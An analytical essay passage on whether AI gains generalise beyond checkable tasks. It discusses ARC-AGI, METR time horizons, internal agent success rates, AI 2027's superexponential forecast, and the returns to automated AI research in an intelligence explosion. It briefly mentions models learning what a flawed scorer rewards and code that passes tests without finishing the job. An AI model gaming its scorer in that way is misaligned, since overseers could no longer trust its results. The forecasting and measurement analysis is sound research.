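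The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that there is a single thing to measure. The term "artificial intelligence" covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots, and grouping these together creates the illusion of one technology that learns flexibly. Bender distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation". A system may work on new data of the kind it was built for. A type of algorithm may work on many kinds of training data, even though each trained system is specialised. Or an algorithm may learn as flexibly as people do. Bender considers the third far more problematic than the others. Bender argues that researchers pursuing it have accepted the size of a dataset, or the claimed variety of its tasks, as a stand-in for generality, which has led to unsupported claims about general "language understanding".

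This is a sound objection to charts that put a Go program and a chatbot on the same line. It applies less to METR's chart or the ECI, where each point represents one model's results on many tests. The third meaning still needs its own evidence, and a long list of tasks isn't enough if developers trained for every task on it. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), Timnit Gebru and Bender extend the criticism to that summer's mathematical results, which they call less novel than the companies made them sound.

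The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI still lacks reliable generalisation beyond its training data. In the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, the networks answered 1110. They had learned which digit usually came last instead of the copying rule, which a child would have recognised. In 2025 Marcus made the same complaint about reasoning models, citing a study by Apple researchers in which the models failed completely at large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs. Critics of the study replied that a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, too many to fit within the models' output limit.

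The limit this position describes keeps moving as training data expands. A network trained on even numbers has never seen an odd one, but it is much harder to say what lies outside the training data of a model trained on most of the internet and huge numbers of generated problems. If developers can include almost everything of economic value in the training data, Marcus can be right about how networks learn and still be wrong about what they will be able to do.

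Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions and lets the system plan. Because text describes little of the physical world, he wants systems to learn mainly from video and other sensory data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. LeCun has also argued that errors must accumulate in any model that writes one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a 10,000-word answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

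Current models complete tasks that need far more text than that. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice mistakes and go back. Later models have therefore weakened this part of LeCun's case. His claim about physical understanding is separate, and neither software tasks nor mathematics can test it.

Perhaps most surprisingly, Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, called language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argued that they learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, and expects systems that do learn from experience to overtake them. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the 2019 essay already asks for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model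 trained on human writing starts out containing a great deal of what people have discovered. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly meets the objection, since the model learns from the results of its attempts. But that learning normally ends when the company releases the model, and Sutton wants it to continue on the job.

Of these critics, only François Chollet, an AI researcher, has turned the objection into a series of public tests.

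### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it needs. A high score on a task shows skill, but a system can gain that skill through enough training data, so the score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If two students get the same mark, the one who studied for a week is a better learner than the one who studied for a year.

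Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore use puzzles that a system can't have practised in exactly the same form. In the original 2019 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Language models scored close to zero for years, even as developers made them vastly larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The best models now score 98.5%.

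That result weakened both sides' positions. Pretraining on ever more text had barely helped, contrary to the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis. But the system that succeeded was a language model with reinforcement learning and more computation for each problem, rather than the fundamentally different kind of system that many critics had called for. Chollet had said earlier in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark quoted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). OpenAI had included part of the public practice set in o3's training, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

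ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. Less than two years later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The foundation's competition is more telling, because systems must run offline on very little computing power. The limit is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

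The competition result shows progress in efficiency, at least in the cost of each answer. But it weakens ARC-AGI-2 as a test of general ability, because the winning programs were built only for these puzzles. If a narrow program can score 91%, a general model's score of 96% doesn't prove that the model solved the puzzles by general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out how each game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games "isolate abstract reasoning" because they require little other knowledge, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Human performance defines a score of 100%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz called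 these scores surprisingly low even for a hard new test. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% by summer, until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

Part of this rise came from a change in the test setup. Under the original setup, a model lost its earlier reasoning after each move and had to figure out much of the game again. OpenAI found that scores tripled when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to all customers and weren't made for the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with its reasoning preserved, and 62.7% at a cost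 of $26,000 under the standard setup.

So some of what had looked like weak reasoning was poor memory, and the low scores of early 2026 were a poor measure of how well the models could reason about something new. The memory problem still counts against them under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which includes long-term memory.

The games also bear on LeCun's objection. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati that solved all the public games for $2,986. Tycho uses an AI model to write a program that simulates the game, which is in effect a world model written as code. It tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The games have simple, exact rules, unlike the physical world LeCun has in mind, and because they are public, developers could tune their systems to them. But a system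 based on current models can evidently build and use a world model.

Scores across the three versions offer another look at the shared factor:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

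The smaller models do well on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles and almost completely fail at ARC-AGI-3's games. A supporter of the narrow-gains view would say that their developers trained them on grid puzzles and the skill didn't carry over. But the ECI formula can produce the same pattern from a single ability, if ARC-AGI-3 is hard and its scores rise steeply once a model is good enough. To fit both DeepSeek's model and Claude Fable 5.2, ARC-AGI-3's slope would have to be about 4.5 times that of ARC-AGI-2. The two tests also rank models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models that ARC Prize lists with both scores between 7 October and 17 November 2026.

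None of the three versions fully measures efficiency in acquiring a skill, as Chollet defined it. The leaderboards show the cost of solving the puzzles, but efficiency also depends on everything the system practised beforehand, which companies don't disclose. A person learns one of these games in minutes after a few decades of ordinary life, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games GPT-6.2 had played before it was tested.

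### A new proof as a test case

The two views are hardest to tell apart in mathematics, and the cycle double cover conjecture is a good example. It dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops such that each line lies on exactly two of them.

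For a cube this is easy, because each of its 12 edges borders exactly two of the six faces, so the outlines of the faces are the required loops. The same method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on a flat surface without its lines crossing. Another argument covers graphs in which three lines meet at every point and the lines can be coloured with three colours so that no two of the same colour meet. The red and blue lines together form closed loops, as do the red and green, and the blue and green. Each colour appears in two of these three pairs, so every line is covered twice. The difficult graphs are those that need more than three colours. Mathematicians had long known that a proof for these would settle the conjecture, but no one had found one before GPT-5.6 Sol.

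The proof rules out the crudest form of the narrow-gains view, that a model can only retrieve or lightly edit what it has read, because there was no existing proof to retrieve. Gebru and Bender's complaint about novelty doesn't change this. A proof can use only familiar techniques, as many human proofs do, and still settle a question that experts had failed to answer for about 50 years.

The more careful form of the view could still be right. Graph theory has decades of published papers, including many partial results on this conjecture. A developer can generate mathematical problems in large numbers and check the answers automatically, so a model can get far more practice than any mathematician. Because each step of a proof is either valid or not, a system can also try many approaches and discard the failures. Someone who believes that computing, data and targeted training lead to separate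 skills should therefore expect mathematics to be among the first fields where AI produces something new.

Evidence favours one view only to the extent that the other view made it less likely. Suppose a reader gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks such a proof had a 60% chance of arriving by 2026 if AI has a general ability and a 40% chance if its skills are separate. The proof should raise that reader's confidence in general ability from 50% to 60%. For a comparable discovery in a field with little data and no automatic checking, the chances might be 60% and 10%, which should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 86%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people can agree that the proof is a great achievement and still disagree about what it implies for other kinds of work.

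GPT-5.6 Sol's other results don't settle the matter either. A person who could prove the conjecture would presumably find simple puzzle games easy, but the model did very badly at them at first. Separate skills would produce that kind of uneven profile. Then changing two settings tripled its score, and within four months a successor had mastered the games. These scores are compatible with growth in a general ability, but also with OpenAI having trained its models for games as well. Only a comparison with a model that never had the extra training could show which it was.

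## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment and everyday work

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models to see which gains depend on targeted practice, but they can look at how models do on work that is hard to train for because nobody can check the results quickly. If the general-ability view is right, models should improve at this work as their scores in code and mathematics rise. If the narrow-gains view is right, their performance on it should fall further behind those scores.

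### Why training favours quick checks

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A test program can score thousands of attempts at a coding exercise in minutes, and it always gives the same code the same score. The choice of a research direction is harder to score, because it may take months to produce results and even a good choice can fail through bad luck.

Unreliable scoring makes learning slower. If a scorer marks each attempt right or wrong, and each mark is correct with probability q, the measured difference between a good approach and a worse one is only 2q − 1 times the true difference. Detecting it takes about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many attempts as with a perfect scorer. That is about 1.6 times as many if the scorer is right 90% of the time, and 25 times as many if it is right 60% of the time. More attempts don't help if the errors are systematic, because the model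 learns whatever the scorer wrongly rewards, such as a confident tone. Developers can have people or other models grade research plans, but *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* doubts that such substitutes will be enough.

The two views agree that training works best on tasks where results can be checked quickly, but they differ on what a model learns from it. To fix a program, a model has to plan, keep track of what it has tried and detect its mistakes. On the general-ability view, these skills are useful almost anywhere, so judgment should improve too, perhaps with a delay. The narrow-gains view holds that the model has mostly learned to keep trying until the tests pass, which helps little on tasks that have no tests.

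According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

Ease of checking may not fully explain which tasks AIs do well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on a range of factors, then compared the grades with how hard each task was for AIs. Simple, measurable properties described the pattern poorly. But this was a weak test of Greenblatt's idea, because a program scores all of METR's older tasks, so they differ little in how easy they are to check.

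### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers parts of AI research that call for judgment. In one test, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers score the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR's own assessment is milder, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both accounts can be true if the bar is for designs worth considering and METR's staff expect more from a design they would use.

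In another test, models rate philosophical arguments and do worse than people. The test is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Researchers can use the ratings to score a kind of judgment, but developers could also train models on such ratings. A higher score would then no longer be good evidence that skill in code had carried over to judgment.

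METR saw a similar contrast in its tests of individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

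These results show that judgment lags behind, but not that it has stopped improving. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is what the general-ability view predicts. The narrow-gains view can also explain it, if Anthropic trained its models on research work. No one can convert two verbal ratings into a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

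### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also observe how well agents do the work researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for tasks of two lengths.

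| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Ease of checking does not seem to explain all of this variation, since a developer can test whether that code works and how fast it runs. The difference may come from the size of the codebase, or monitoring may be easier.

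In OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures use the same method, they are probably weak evidence about judgment, because the results of judgment are often the hardest to classify. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

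Researchers' choices affect the rates too. They presumably give agents the tasks they expect to go well, which makes the rates higher than they would be for research work as a whole. But they have also been handing over longer and higher-level tasks as agents improve, which can hide progress. In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but some of those interventions may only have saved time on tasks the agent would have finished alone.

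Agents can be worth paying for even if they often fail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a similar overall judgment. It found that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that people remained involved, and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Ramez Naam's comparison, described next, implies that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

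### How Naam compares benchmarks with real work

Naam argues that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the time horizon implied by benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

The numerator of each ratio is a METR horizon that Naam derives from a model's ECI score. The denominator is the length of task at which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning the benchmark estimate is for the same models as the company's data.

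Naam also makes a comparison with the best models available on 1 September 2026, for which the ECI implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. If the model-matched ratios use the same internal figures, they are based on benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours. Naam's ratios for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are 111 and 114.

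OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. For October, the rate fell from 46% to 35% as task length doubled. METR's logistic formula gives a curve through those two points, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The same calculation for March gives the other row.

| OpenAI's research tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
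|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12.

The table also bears on Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. In the table, the 80% horizon grows by only 30% in seven months, while it would have almost quadrupled at METR's November rate. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's November rate of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run rate of seven.

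The 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. METR had warned about this effect in January. If METR's horizons grew at the November rate at both thresholds, the gap roughly tripled at 80% success but widened by only about half at 50%.

### Objections to the ratios

Naam lists three objections: that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

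Ho and colleagues found that the ECI predicts METR's horizons fairly well. The larger problem is the 80% horizon. Moss thinks METR overstates it about tenfold, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to about three. METR's alternative curves raise the horizon by up to a factor of two, which would increase the ratio to as much as 66. The estimate of 26.7 hours is especially uncertain because it is close to the upper limit of METR's older tasks.

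Anthropic's possible lead affects the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models only with its own. Anthropic's agents might still do better on real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but outsiders can't easily tell. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. What Anthropic has published doesn't suggest that its agents are an exception. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 calls the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

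Real requests can be impossible to complete because they are contradictory or depend on missing data. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Recalculating the October curve for the possible tasks alone raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which halves the ratio but still leaves a large gap. The March figure rises only from 13 minutes to 17, so the horizon would have doubled in seven months instead of growing by 30%. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the gap is widening quickly more than the claim that it exists. The 15% is only an assumption, and a better correction would require data on how often OpenAI's researchers complete the same tasks themselves.

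The two horizons may also be based on different people's time. METR times capable outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make repairs to METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, a task it rates at 12 minutes might be rated at one to four hours on METR's scale. That difference alone could reduce the ratio of 33 to between two and seven, but it couldn't explain a widening gap unless OpenAI had changed how it estimates times.

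The ratio between two time horizons is also a poor measure of how much a model must improve to get from one to the other. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a model would need almost no improvement to go from a 12-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and small changes in success rates could change the estimated horizon a lot within that range.

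The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, and 33 is probably too high as a measure of how much harder real work is for AI. It seems fairly certain that there is a gap, though. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection.

### Tidy tasks and real projects

Critics had expected a gap like this before the companies published their data. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived for anyone to learn much from them about real work. A program can score every task, and none involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks penalize a single mistake or limit the resources an agent may use, and the setting rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

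METR itself had pointed out these differences and rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors" that make work more realistic. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, and it shows that the main chart overstates how well AI does real work. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success had risen at a similar rate on both halves, which suggests a lasting disadvantage on messy tasks more than a plateau. Even the messier tasks could be scored by a program, so these results are evidence about messy software work, not judgment in general.

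Witkin's other main criticism is of the human timings. METR paid people by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus, so most had little reason to hurry. Witkin argues that the errors in the timings grow with task length, because experts would save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, actual growth is slower than the chart shows.

Other errors make growth look slower than it is. In recordings of tasks that took five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This fixed overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, so the early models' horizons are too high and true growth is faster. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspected, that would also hide some of the growth. Witkin is right that the errors needn't be constant,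 but this doesn't show that the trend is too steep.

An AI can also pass an automatic test without finishing the job. Many AI code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the real project, according to a METR note linked in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

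Productivity trials come closer to measuring practical value because they include the time people spend giving instructions and checking the results. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers who worked on their own projects. Benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time, but tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

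That figure is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The second trial doesn't support the claim that AI slows experienced developers down, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for the gain either.

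METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by giving everyone some AI model. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. So a better model can make people considerably faster at real research work, at least when success is measured by how fast a script runs. The pilot can't show whether a better model would also speed up deciding which script is worth improving.

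*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests a way to connect such trials with the benchmarks. It argues that the time a task takes humans probably isn't enough to measure how hard it is for AI, and proposes tracking several attributes, including the combined human and AI cost of completing the task. A tool that still needs human help could then score well if that help was cheap.

### A constant gap and a growing gap

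A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays a forecast without changing the trend, as would a constant error in the human timings. Naam's ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so if the rest of the extrapolation holds, it delays the forecast by only about 18 months at METR's November rate, or about three years at its long-run rate.

If the gap grows, the time horizon on real work takes longer to double, so the delay is longer for more distant targets. The table shows when agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from one work week in November 2026 for METR's tasks and from the October figures calculated above for OpenAI's.

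| Tasks and success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's, 50% | 40 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's, 50%, constant gap | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | late 2028 |
| OpenAI's, 50%, growing gap | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2029 |
| OpenAI's, 80%, constant gap | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 2029 |
| OpenAI's, 80%, growing gap | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
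| OpenAI's, 80%, growing gap, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 34 minutes | 7 months | 2031 |

Whether the gap is constant or growing makes little difference at 50% success. At 80%, a growing gap can add more than a decade of delay, but most of that delay disappears if 15% of the tasks are impossible. Four success rates from one company are too little evidence to support or rule out a date of 2041. The threshold that matters depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if failures are easy to spot, as they usually are in software, but few employers would give it a month of work that they couldn't check.

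OpenAI's figures are evidence against the strongest form of the narrow-gains view. On real research tasks, which are messier than benchmarks, the length of task that agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every five months. But much of this work is programming, so the figures mostly show that skill carries over from tidy software tasks to messy ones. There is far less evidence that it carries over to judgment, as premise 3 requires if a software trend is to predict directly when AGI will arrive.

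## AI that speeds up AI research

A forecaster who doubts that skill in software carries over to judgment can still expect AGI soon if they accept the indirect form of premise 4, in which AI automates AI research. If automation accelerates progress, extending METR's trend line gives dates that are too late, because people did most of the research that produced the trend.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) thinks AIs will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel expects automated research to pack so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer.

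### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the first n doublings together take

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings it includes. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of the 40 months they would take at a constant pace, and twenty take 35 months instead of 80. Going from a work week to the 125-year horizon in Moss's analysis takes 29 months instead of 50.

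The formula gives infinity after 40 months. No physical quantity can follow the formula that far, so a forecaster can use the curve only up to a finite target, and has to explain why the curve should hold until then.

### The curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project used a curve of this kind in one of the models behind *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when there will be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model.

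In the model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add 36 doublings without changing that date. titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although with a 5% reduction the curve would have reached infinity after 90 months. METR's shorter recent doubling time was weak support for the curve, since progress might simply have switched once to a faster exponential.

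The nanosecond example is a little unfair, because anyone who believed that AI was still working at that scale would have no reason to keep the same schedule of doubling times. But it shows that the forecasters' choice of schedule affects the date much more than METR's measurement of the current horizon does.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It conceded that a bug had made its forecast about nine months too early. (It later moved the dates by more than that.) It also agreed that many curves fit the data and that its original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped. But it concluded that it should have given such growth more weight than the original 45%, for two reasons.

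One reason is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The other reason is that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. Someone who can run a 1,000-year project needs few new skills to run a 2,000-year one, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

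The argument from infinite horizons seems right about where the curve must end if AI overtakes people at everything. But it doesn't show that the doubling time has begun to shrink steadily, or that 10% is the right rate. METR's data don't show a steady decline either, since the 3.6-month doubling time in November was no shorter than the January estimate for models released since 2024.

Both reasons concern how long a task AI can do with a given amount of effective compute, not automated research, and the model adds the speed-up from automation in a separate step. A steepening line on METR's chart would therefore be poor evidence that AI is improving itself, because horizons could curve upwards even if people still did all the research. The AI Futures Project expects the ECI, by contrast, to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute.

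### When the feedback sustains itself

The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) can mean any feedback from better AI to faster AI research, or only feedback strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) avoid the term because of this ambiguity and ask how strong the feedback is.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) frames the question as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work.

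Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes 4 months.

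| r | Time for each new doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years |
| 1 | the same | 40 months |
| 1.18 | 10% shorter | 26 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months |

The outcome depends heavily on r. Nobody knows its value well enough to choose between these rows, and r could fall as the remaining ideas get harder. The METR note describes its attempt to estimate such parameters as very loose, and identifies the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

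Even if r stays above 1, each trip around the loop takes time. On the 10% curve, the 30th doubling would take less than six days and the 50th about 17 hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. That seems unlikely, because developers have to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Growth could still be faster than exponential without any such date, and a straight-line forecast of AGI would then be too late.

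### Bottlenecks in the research

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. While it does only part of it, the rest limits the gain, as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objects. Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Speeding up half the work tenfold makes the whole 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast.

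The law treats the share as fixed, but AI companies are trying to raise it. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by running many quick tests instead of thinking hard about one. The objection is therefore strongest where part of the work can't be automated or avoided. In AI research, the obvious candidate is the time and computing power that experiments need.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

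(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, ten times the labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. If software accounts for half of progress and training runs keep growing at the same rate, ten times the labour makes overall progress about 2.3 times as fast.

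In this formula, enough labour can always make up for scarce computing power. A more pessimistic economist would expect extra labour to become nearly useless once all the chips are in use, because researchers who can't test an idea can't tell whether it works. The two assumptions give similar results for small speed-ups but very different results for large ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

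The best evidence on how much AI has already sped up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

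METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

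METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress at Anthropic without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

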